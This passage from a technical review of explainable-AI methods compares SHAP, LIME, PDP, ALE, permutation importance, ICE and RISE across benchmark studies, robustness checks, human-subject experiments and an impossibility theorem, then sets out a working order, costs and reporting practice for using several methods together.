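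ALE, SHAP and LIME (without binning or a penalty) all get the same score. For example, the SHAP value of x2 is x2·x3, which averages zero both among the rows with x2 = +1 and among those with x2 = −1, so its curve is flat. The low score comes from the model, so switching between these methods won't improve it. Splitting the rows by x3, as REPID does, raises the score to 1 in each half.

### Results on real and synthetic data

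Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, with between 270 and 8,192 rows and between 5 and 57 columns. They also generated nine synthetic datasets, each with 2,000 rows and eight features. Five of these had independent features, with interactions accounting for anywhere from none to about three quarters of the signal's variance. The other four had correlated features. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on each dataset, using 20 random splits into training and test rows.

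The table gives the average R² on the real datasets. In the last column, a regression first chose one multiplier for each curve.

| Source of the curves | Curves added as they are | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Binned predictions, no explanation | not tested | 0.781 |

SHAP came first and LIME last, and the gap between PDP and ALE was too small to count as a difference. Rescaling helped LIME most because its penalty shrinks the coefficients, so its curves tend to have roughly the right shape but are too flat. Rescaling also reduced SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of SHAP's advantage was in estimating the size of the effects.

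The last row is a control for the smoothing step. SHAP and LIME curves are averages over bins of real rows, and the averaging alone might account for a good score. Selbæk and Hammer therefore binned the model's predictions in the same way, without any explanation method. PDP, ALE and SHAP all scored higher than this control, although the difference for ALE was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They conclude that every explanation method beats the control, but they left LIME out of that comparison, and LIME's rescaled score of 0.762 is below the control's 0.781. The margins are also small, so plotting the average prediction against each feature recovers nearly as much of the model as SHAP does.

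The ranking in the table doesn't hold for all data, because the order of the methods depends on whether the features are correlated. As the proof implies, SHAP scored slightly below PDP on all five synthetic datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP scored above PDP on 12 of 13.

A large gain from rescaling can be a sign of correlated features. With independent features, rescaling the PDPs changed the score by at most 0.4% for three of the four kinds of model, and slightly lowered it for random forests. At a correlation of 0.85, it raised the score by 4% for random forests and 59% for neural networks. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that neural networks extrapolate more wildly to the unrealistic rows that a PDP uses, but they didn't test this. They also estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1–2% at the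 correlations typical of real tables. However, rescaling raised the average PDP score on their real datasets by about 15%, which suggests a larger loss.

They excluded one further real dataset because the PDPs of a single support vector machine reproduced its predictions so badly that this one result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. The average in the table therefore makes PDP look somewhat better than it would with that dataset included.

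The test only adds up one-feature curves, so an explanation can't score higher for describing an interaction. The test also doesn't measure whether a person could understand the explanation, so one that lists small effects for forty features might score very well and be useless to a loan officer.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Researchers have proposed dozens of measures of explanation quality, and these measures need testing too. One way to test a measure is to damage an explanation deliberately and check that its score gets worse.

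In the example, suppose someone swaps the two ends of the PDP for x1, so that the curve falls from 1 to −1. The predictor becomes −x1, its average squared error rises from 4 to 8, and R² drops from 0.2 to −0.6. A measure based only on the sizes of the effects would not change, because the swap leaves those sizes the same.

Selbæk and Hammer damaged the curves for the 13 real datasets, either by adding random noise in proportion to each curve's variation or by shuffling each curve's values along its axis. They then recorded how often six measures scored the intact explanation above the damaged one, which guessing would do half the time.

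| Measure | What it scores | Noise at half the curve's variation | Noise at twice the variation | Shuffled curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing groups of features changes the prediction as their attributions imply | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| R² against the model | Whether the curves reproduce the predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
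| Infidelity | Whether small random input changes have the effect the attributions imply | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | Whether a few features get most of the attribution | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How widely the attribution is spread (less is better) | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

The damaged explanation got better sparseness and complexity scores than the undamaged one in every column. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which concentrates the attribution and improves both scores. Neither measure was designed to detect wrong explanations, but benchmarks often list them next to measures that were, and readers may assume that a better score means a better explanation. Infidelity handled noise well but gave better scores to the shuffled curves than to the unshuffled ones, probably because it depends mostly on the sizes of the attributions.

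The R² test did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and Selbæk and Hammer don't claim that it is better. They note that damaging the curves may favour measures that work on curves. The comparison also shows only whether a measure can distinguish an explanation from a corrupted copy, so a measure that does well may still fail to rank two undamaged explanations from different methods.

Researchers can also damage the model and check that the explanation changes. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) cites 2018 work which found that some image explanation methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, act as edge detectors regardless of what the network has learned. The maps these methods produce can look convincing because people expect to see highlights along an object's edges.

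### Checking attributions against small changes

Software engineers use metamorphic testing when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how its outputs should relate to one another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies the idea to explanations. For example, if income has a larger attribution than age, shifting income should change the prediction more than shifting age by the same amount.

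One study trained 85 models on each of two datasets, California house prices and red wine quality, and kept the 16 housing models and 27 wine models whose error was within 15% of the best. It then explained 50 test rows with SHAP and LIME and counted how often five expected relations failed.

| Expected relation | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature matters more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
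| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in the same ratio as their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

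Both methods distinguished the top feature from the bottom one much more reliably than random attributions, which would be wrong half the time. But the size of an attribution was a poor guide to the size of the effect, especially on the wine data.

Some of these failures occur even though the explanation is correct. In the example, x1 and x2 have equal SHAP values, but shifting x2 changes the prediction twice as much, so the last relation fails. The fourth relation fails with the background row that gives x2 a SHAP value of zero. The relations describe the model's sensitivity to one feature at a time, which is closer to what LIME estimates. This may be why LIME had fewer failures than SHAP in most rows of the table. Spieker and colleagues also say that a failure is a reason to investigate, not proof that the explanation is wrong. Shifting one feature alone can also produce unrealistic rows,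 and they chose the size of the shift from preliminary runs.

SHAP named different top features for about 10–12% of the pairs of models, but LIME did so for only 3% on housing and under 1% on wine. Testing a single model would not have revealed this difference. Either the models rely on the same feature, or LIME fails to show the differences between them. Spieker and colleagues leave this open, but the second possibility is plausible because LIME's wide default kernel averages over much of the data.

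### Stability under repeats and small changes

Rerunning LIME with new seeds measures its sampling noise, but an explanation can also change when the input, the data or the model changes slightly. Sengupta and colleagues combine several such checks in a reliability index:

reliability = 1/(1 + average change in the explanation)

A score of 1 means the explanation never changes. The score is computed separately for noise added to the input, duplicated features, successive versions of a model during training, and neighbouring moments in a time series. The datasets were recordings of brain activity, movement data from phones, and electricity demand in Norway.

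When noise was added to the input, SHAP's attributions changed by an average of 0.95, 0.76 and 0.98 on the three datasets, which gives reliabilities of 0.51, 0.57 and 0.51. Permutation importance scored about 0.50 on all three. Sengupta and colleagues take such results as evidence of widespread unreliability, but this conclusion calls for caution because one of SHAP's reported changes is negative, which their definition rules out. Random attributions also changed less over time than SHAP's on every dataset, so a good score on that part of the index is hard to interpret.

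An explanation method can be stable without being correct. An explainer that returns the same numbers for every input gets a perfect stability score, but a model trained on the features it picked explained none of the variation in the outcome. A model trained on the features picked by multiplying gradients by inputs explained 87% of the variation, even though that method's reliability over time was only 0.21.

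A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly. In the example, changing x3 from +1 to −1 reverses the effect of x2, so an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. Stability is a reasonable requirement only where the model's behavior is stable.

Elangovan and Ting argue that calling a model's explanations stable makes no sense without naming the method that produced them. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the overlap between the two maps, which is 1 if they highlight the same area.

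| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 does with Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could therefore choose the method that makes its product look better, so Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require companies to name the method in their submissions. ResNet50V2 looks the least stable with both methods, so the ranking doesn't depend entirely on the method. The experiment covers only gradient-based maps, though the same could well happen with RISE or LIME. Some of the movement in the maps may also accurately reflect how fine-tuning changed the network.

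### Whether explanations help people

An explanation may describe the model correctly and still not help anyone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates explanations by the decisions they lead to, measuring people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it. In its reanalysis of an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The benefit varied a lot between tasks, and the paper recommends testing people without explanations first, to find out what they are missing.

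More recent results for SHAP and similar tools are less encouraging. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined 3,735 cases in which analysts worked with a model and explanations based on Shapley values. The explanations made the analysts more confident but didn't improve their performance, which is risky if the model is sometimes wrong. Standard measures of explanation quality also didn't reliably predict how clear people found an explanation.

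*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found, over about 6,400 decisions, that the type of explanation affected how often people followed the model's prediction (p = 0.03) but had no detectable effect on how often they were right (p = 0.44). An older experiment described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) found that explaining single predictions had no significant effect on trust, compared with showing only the model's confidence. In another experiment, with 100 participants, longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied.

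Many studies are too small to settle the question. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts were right 81.7% of the time with heat maps and 75% without them, but the study had too few experts for the difference to be statistically significant.

The results also depend on the model's accuracy. If the model is far more accurate than its users, they do best by always following it, and an explanation can add little. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of SHAP explanations and student drop-out, deliberately limited the model's training so that it was about as accurate as people, who got just under 70% of cases right, although simple models had reached over 95%. This gives explanations a fair chance to matter, but the result may not carry over to a bank whose model outperforms its staff.

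Better decisions by the people using an explanation don't prove that it is faithful to the model. A list of genuine signs of pneumonia could help a doctor read an X-ray even if the network had used none of them. A faithful explanation may also fail to help, because people misread it or already knew the information in it.

### Language models as judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *XAI-Arena* tests whether a language model can rate explanations instead. GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rated explanations from SHAP, LIME, PDPs, permutation importance and DiCE, which finds small changes to an input that would alter the prediction. It gave scores from 1 to 7 for eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and usefulness for action, and produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

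SHAP got the highest ratings for faithfulness, permutation importance for simplicity, and DiCE for clarity and usefulness for action. Ratings were generally lowest when the model played an end user.

Forty-eight people also rated SHAP and DiCE explanations of one customer's case, so that these ratings could be compared with human ones. Over 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the average human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with GPT-5.4's. That is fairly strong, but part of it comes from both sets of ratings being generally higher for some qualities than for others, say for clarity than for usefulness. For usefulness alone, the correlation was −0.894. The correlation for any single quality rests on only four explanations, so neither low nor high values mean much. The comparison also didn't include LIME, PDPs or permutation importance.

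The faithfulness ratings are the least convincing. *XAI-Arena* compared the ratings for SHAP and LIME with the results of a deletion test that removed table columns instead of pixels. The rank correlation was −0.127, so explanations that did better on the test didn't tend to get higher ratings. The ratings correlated strongly with stability, at up to 0.749, but this may only be because SHAP was both more stable and rated more highly than LIME.

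GPT-5.4 rated the faithfulness of explanations without running the models it was asked about. The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, and the method alone accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings. The simplest interpretation is that the ratings largely reflect what GPT-5.4 had learned about each method's reputation. Removing the method's name from the prompt, or adding explanations with shuffled values, would be an easy way to test this.

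## Using several methods together

Triangulation means checking a claim about a model with several methods whose errors differ. The argument for it is that a finding supported by several such methods is less likely to be an artefact of one, and that the methods answer different questions, so one can show what another misses.

In the example model f(x) = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the methods address different questions about x2, and no single result is enough to describe it. PFI shows that the model's accuracy depends heavily on x2, ICE curves show that the direction of x2's effect depends on x3, and SHAP gives x2's contribution to one prediction.

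However, the methods measure different things, so their numbers need not match. Their agreement is evidence for a claim only if each method could have contradicted it. All five could have contradicted the claim that the model doesn't use x4, and all five support it. But permutation importance and LIME can rank x1 and x2 differently and both be correct, so agreement between the methods wouldn't be evidence that x2 matters more than x1.

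### How much agreement is worth

The premise about errors needs numbers. Suppose two methods each wrongly flag an unused feature as important 20% of the time. If r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both flag it is

0.2² + r·0.2·0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16·r

If two methods are each wrong 20% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 20% when the errors always coincide, in which case the second method adds nothing.

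Suppose a model has 20 features but uses only five, and each method flags a used feature 80% of the time. The table shows the expected result of keeping only the features that both methods flag, assuming the correlation between the methods' errors is the same for misses as for false flags.

| Rule | Unused features flagged, of 15 | Used features flagged, of 5 | Share of flagged features that are used |
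|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Both methods, independent errors | 0.6 | 3.2 | 84% |
| Both methods, correlation 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 67% |
| Both methods, identical errors | 3 | 4 | 57% |

Requiring both methods to agree also means missing more of the features the model uses. If their errors are independent, 36% of these features are missed, compared with 20% for one method. An auditor looking for any use of a protected characteristic should probably follow up a feature that either method flags, which would catch 96% of the used features but produce more false alarms.

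The 20% is invented, but an analyst can estimate the real rate by adding columns of random numbers to the data before training. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) did this with small neural networks in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*. LIME put at least one random column among its top five features 11.8% of the time on electricity data, and SmoothGrad did so 43.1% of the time on bank marketing data. Some of these flags may be correct, since a trained network can make slight use of a worthless column. An analyst could get a rough value for r by running two methods on the same instances and counting how often both flag the same random column.

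### Errors that coincide

The most serious objection is that the five methods aren't independent, because all of them feed the model altered inputs. Permutation importance and SHAP with marginal replacement draw replacement values the same way. Sengupta and colleagues found both SHAP and permutation importance unstable under noise, redundant features and correlation over time. Their index has problems, but the result fits the idea that these two methods tend to fail together.

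Counting methods as votes is therefore misleading. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME results for a random forest alongside the if-then rules from its trees. On the German credit data, all four sources indicated that savings below 100 marks count towards a bad credit risk. For the column on other instalment plans, the three attribution methods agreed, but the rules showed the opposite effect.

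The three-to-one split is weaker evidence than it looks, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP estimate closely related quantities, and KernelSHAP and LIME both query the forest on unrealistic rows. The rules come from the trees' branches and require no altered rows, so they are the most independent of the four. Their weakness is that a split affecting very few applicants counts as much as one affecting most of them. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about this column, which seems right.

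Analysts can address this objection by choosing a check that does not share the suspected weakness. If they suspect that unrealistic rows are distorting the result, they can shuffle correlated columns together or retrain the model without the feature. Another method that relies on the same kind of altered row would be a poor check, even if its formula is very different.

### Causes and convenient choices

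Another objection is that agreement among the methods doesn't show that the model is correct, fair or causally valid. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their display.

Sarpong and Commey list causal claims made in applied papers, such as the claim that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the feature's attribution. In the example, this is wrong even about the model. The SHAP value of x2 is 1, so the claim implies that lowering x2 from +1 to −1 lowers the prediction by 2, but the prediction falls by 4. A claim about what would happen to a borrower also needs a trial or a defensible causal model. Triangulation can't replace either, so the objection is correct, but it only limits the conclusions that agreement between methods can support.

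Using more methods also gives a dishonest or hopeful analyst more explanations to choose from. Suppose a lender's model uses applicants' sex, and each of five methods would reveal this 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one method fails to reveal it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the lender could publish only that method's result. Analysts can prevent this by choosing the methods, settings and cases before seeing any results, and by reporting every method they ran. A regulator can't easily verify that the choices were made beforehand, but can ask for the code and rerun it.

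### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even when the methods agree perfectly, they describe only one model. Another model might make the same decisions for different reasons. Thackshanaramana (2026) tried to measure this in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*.

The study trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, random forests and logistic regression. With three random seeds, this gave 360 models. It then selected the test rows on which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total, and compared the models' SHAP rankings in pairs.

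Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. For people in the census income data, XGBoost's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for reliance on sex could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two models that classify these people identically.

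The example model shows how this can happen. At (1, 1, 1, 1), its SHAP values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, while those of its best linear approximation, x1, are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A linear model can't represent the product x2·x3, so its SHAP values can't reflect it. Both predictions are positive, so a lender that approves positive scores would approve this applicant under either model.

There are three reasons to doubt the size of the reported gap:

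- "The same prediction" means the same class. One model may have given a probability of 51% and the other 99%, in which case their explanations ought to differ.
- Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so some of the difference may come from the explainers. In a smaller test with LIME for every model, the gap between the two averages fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear surrogates, which is also possible.
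- A control experiment compared XGBoost models trained with different seeds and found a rank correlation of exactly 1. At its default settings XGBoost samples neither rows nor columns, so the seeds probably produced identical models. The control would then say little about variation from training.

The average correlation between two neural networks was also only 0.552, so the kind of model does not explain everything. The direction of the result is still plausible, and the copied-feature models x1 and (x1 + x4)/2 show that equally accurate models can have different attributions.

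Whether triangulation should include other models depends on the claim. A refused applicant is entitled to an explanation of the model used to refuse them, so other models are irrelevant. But a claim about the data, such as "savings predict repayment", should also hold for other accurate models. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same row. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana chose these thresholds on the same datasets, so they are a rough guide at best.

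### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what some attributions can reveal, and adding similar methods doesn't remove it. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete*, meaning they satisfy the efficiency axiom, and *linear*. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

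Suppose two lenders' models use only income, and an applicant earns 30,000. Between the incomes in the table, the scores follow straight lines.

| Income | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Score in model D | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the background consists of two people who earn 20,000 and 40,000, their average score is 0 in both models. The SHAP value of income is therefore +5 in both, even though a slightly higher income would help the applicant in model C and hurt them in model D.

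The theorem generalises this. An analyst wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an instance, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest probability over all models with the second. For any rule that uses only the attributions,

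specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. So in the worst case, no rule can beat guessing.

The proof uses the same idea as the table. For any behaviour near the instance and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by changing how the model behaves outside the neighbourhood. This requires some background data outside the neighbourhood and a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks. It doesn't work for linear models, where the attributions do reveal the direction.

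A worst-case theorem may not matter much if trained models rarely behave like the worst case, so the paper also includes experiments. The experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. The researchers moved one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution had predicted the direction in which the output changed, or predicted whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. LIME sampled very close to the instance in these experiments, so its better results may not hold at the package's default kernel width.

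This matters when combining methods because every complete and linear method fails on the same pair of models. Integrated gradients, averaged over the same two background people, also attributes +5 to income in both models. The two methods must agree, so the applicant can't learn from their agreement whether to seek a higher income. An ICE curve can show this with one extra prediction, at an income of 31,000.

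Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries of this kind. Suppose the output is 0 at the instance, never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, and reaches at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. Then n random queries detect the change with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, and ten features require roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The test never reports a change when none exists.

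The theorem limits what an analyst can infer from certain attributions. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but it doesn't show this, and in the income example the methods agree perfectly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions with a group of correlated features, and finds that attributions to whole groups can succeed where attributions to single features fail. This is another reason to group correlated features before comparing methods.

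### Combining explanations or keeping them apart

When explanation methods disagree, some researchers combine their explanations. Elangovan and Ting mention AGREE, which weights attributions by each explainer's confidence, and PASTA, which aligns explanations with human preferences. Aligning explanations with preferences seems risky for anyone looking for faults in a model, for the same reason that choosing an explanation by intuition is.

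Averaging makes sense for estimates of the same quantity, such as ten KernelSHAP runs with the same background, because it reduces noise, but it makes much less sense for different quantities. In the earlier model x1 + x4, the mean absolute SHAP values are 1 and 1, and the PFI scores are 2 and 0. If an analyst rescales each pair to add up to 1 and averages them, x1 gets 0.75 and x4 gets 0.25. These averages hide that x4 moves every prediction as much as x1 does and that it doesn't help accuracy. They also depend on which methods are included, since adding another version of SHAP would raise x4's share.

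*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) aggregates explanations over several kinds of model, including random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. This can help with claims about the data, as long as readers can still see how much the explanations vary between models. An average over models doesn't explain any one of them, so it wouldn't suit an applicant who wants to know why a particular model refused them.

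Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model rather than the explanations. Their method, PEAR, adds a penalty during training when two explanations of the same prediction disagree:

total loss = (1 − λ)·prediction loss + λ·disagreement penalty

The penalty combines the correlation between the attributions with the correlation between their ranks. They trained for agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients because training requires differentiable explanations. On California housing data with λ = 0.5, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training.

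Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on the electricity data, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model. The networks became more nearly linear, but that alone doesn't explain the gain in agreement, because agreement hardly improved when the researchers made other networks about equally linear by penalising large weights. Random columns appeared in LIME's top five slightly less often, 9.1% of the time instead of 11.8%, which is evidence that the explanations don't agree only because they have become uninformative.

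PEAR may be useful to a developer who hasn't yet trained a model and can accept a small loss of accuracy. It can't help explain a model already in use. A developer who has trained a model to make its explanations agree also can't cite their agreement as an independent check.

For most purposes, it seems better to report each method's result separately, along with the question it answers, than to combine the results into a single number. The reader has more to interpret, but each result has a clear meaning.

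### A working order for a table model

The order below starts with questions about the whole dataset and uses the computationally intensive local methods only on chosen cases. Before starting, the analyst should write down the decision the explanation is meant to inform, measure the model's error on held-out rows, and group strongly correlated columns.

1. Compute PFI on the held-out rows with about ten shuffles. Stop here if the only question is which columns the model's accuracy depends on and the intervals are narrow enough to answer it. If they overlap, use more rows before trying another method.
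2. Draw ICE curves for the features with high scores, and for any sensitive feature whatever its score, since a model can use a feature without benefiting from it. Stop if the question is about direction and the curves are nearly parallel. Otherwise colour or split them to find the interaction.
3. Choose the cases to explain before computing any local explanation. A sensible set might include a typical row, a row near the decision threshold, a large error, and a row from each group of ICE curves. If someone has asked about their own case, that is the case to explain.
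4. Compute SHAP values for these cases against a background that matches the question, and repeat the run to measure the noise. Stop if the question is how a prediction's distance from that background divides among the features.
5. Run LIME as a check on local direction, at several kernel widths and with the samples centred on the instance. Its slopes should have the same signs as the ICE curves at that point. If they don't, look for a wide kernel, binning or a curve that bends nearby.
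6. Test the resulting claim with a direct query. If the claim is that a smaller loan would raise the score, enter a smaller loan.

On the example model, PFI with a joint shuffle shows that features interact, and colouring the ICE curves of x2 by x3 splits them into two groups. The analyst might then pick one row from each group, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, 1).

| Instance | Prediction | SHAP values | LIME slopes, centred and without bins |
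|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | −1 | 1, −1, −1, 0 | 1, −2, 2, 0 |

In the second row, x3 has a negative SHAP value but a positive slope, as tenure did in the lender's two explanations. The ICE curve shows that both are right, because changing x3 to +1 raises the prediction from −1 to 3.

Two rules apply at every step. If the predictions on altered rows are absurd, such as a negative house price, the analyst should stop and fix the replacement method, because further explanation methods would probably inherit the problem. If two methods still disagree after the analyst has matched their outputs, features and backgrounds and measured their noise, the analyst should report both answers, because running more methods until one answer prevails amounts to choosing the convenient explanation.

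### A working order for an image model

PFI and ICE are of little use for pixels, which have no fixed meaning from one photograph to the next. RISE, LIME and SHAP can be compared if they score the same regions.

1. Fix the class to explain, divide the image into perhaps 50 regions, and choose a masking colour. Check which colour the network really receives after preprocessing.
2. Run RISE twice with different seeds, average each map within the regions, and subtract the average output over all masks. If the two runs disagree about the top regions, add masks. If all regions score close to the average even with many masks, stop, because the masks have probably ruined the image for the network.
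3. Run LIME and KernelSHAP on the same regions with the same masking colour.
4. Repeat all three with a second kind of masking, such as blurring or inpainting.
5. Hide the top regions, then show only those regions, and record the output each time.

Repeating the analysis with different masking is more informative than comparing the methods, because with one masking colour all three methods test the model on the same kind of unnatural picture. Some agreement is even guaranteed. If RISE shows or hides whole regions with p = 0.5 and LIME weights all its samples equally, then LIME's coefficient for a region and the difference between RISE's average scores with that region shown and hidden both estimate the Banzhaf value, so a match would show only that the software works.

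The analyst can stop when the same regions rank highest across seeds and both kinds of masking, and hiding them lowers the score. If the highest-ranked regions change with the masking, the evidence doesn't identify any part of the image as most important. If RISE and SHAP still differ under matched settings, this suggests that three or more regions interact, and the analyst can then test those regions together directly.

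### What it costs

The table shows the number of model calls for 20 features, 1,000 rows and ten repeats. The sample sizes for LIME and KernelSHAP come from Thackshanaramana, and the KernelSHAP count here also uses 100 background rows.

| Method | Calculation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| PFI, whole dataset | 20 features × 1,000 rows × 10 shuffles | 200,000 |
| ICE, whole dataset | 20 features × 1,000 rows × 20 grid values, no repeats needed | 400,000 |
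| LIME, one instance | 5,000 samples × 10 seeds | 50,000 |
| KernelSHAP, one instance | 1,000 coalitions × 100 background rows × 10 seeds | 1,000,000 |
| RISE, one image | 4,000 masks × 10 seeds | 40,000 |

PFI also needs 1,000 calls to compute the original error. TreeSHAP makes no model calls because it works on the trees themselves, so using it for boosted trees or random forests removes the largest entry from the count of model calls.

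Explaining all 1,000 rows once takes 5 million model calls with LIME and 100 million with KernelSHAP. In the working order, selecting cases therefore comes before computing local explanations. With five cases and ten seeds, LIME needs 250,000 calls and KernelSHAP 5 million. A small table model that handles 100,000 rows a second would finish these five-case runs, together with PFI and ICE, in about a minute.

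Image networks are slower, and at 200 images a second, ten RISE runs take over three minutes for one photograph. Two runs are usually enough to reveal an unstable map, so the analyst can do the other eight only for images where the answer matters. The same runs can produce a map for every class, because a classifier returns all its class scores at once.

### DIANNA

An analyst who takes each method from a separate package has to reconcile different input formats and defaults. *DIANNA* (Ranguelova, Meijer and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source Python package that offers LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP through one interface. The Netherlands eScience Center and SURF developed it for scientists, including those who aren't AI experts. The package accepts models in ONNX, an open format that many machine-learning frameworks can export to, so a laboratory can keep using the package after changing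 frameworks.

According to its documentation, DIANNA includes several methods because each approaches explanation differently and is limited on its own, which is much the same as the argument for triangulation. Ranguelova and colleagues used published criteria for assessing explainers to select the three methods, and object that other libraries' developers rarely explain how they chose theirs. The 2022 version handled images and text, with support for tables and time series planned. It also came with simple test data, including pictures of geometric shapes, on which a non-expert can judge whether a heat map makes sense.

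DIANNA makes it easier to compare how LIME, RISE and SHAP summarise a model's responses. All three methods mask the input, so comparing them doesn't independently check the masking itself. DIANNA doesn't include PFI and ICE, the methods best suited to tabular data.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the settings behind a single attribution. A report that relies on several methods should also state:

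- the claim under test, and the question each method answers about it
- the model version, the output explained and the error on held-out rows
- how the analyst chose the cases, and whether this happened before any results were available
- each method's main settings: the loss and number of shuffles for PFI, the grid for ICE, the kernel width and binning for LIME, the background for SHAP, and the number of masks, p and masking colour for RISE
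- the variation between repeated runs of each method
- every method tried, including those that disagreed or failed
- which methods share a way of altering the input, so that readers don't count them as independent
- how the model's predictions on altered inputs compare with those on real ones
- whether other models of similar accuracy give the same result, if the claim is about the data

The findings can be short if each number comes with its method and setting, as in "shuffling x2 raises the squared error by 8 (PFI, all 16 rows)".
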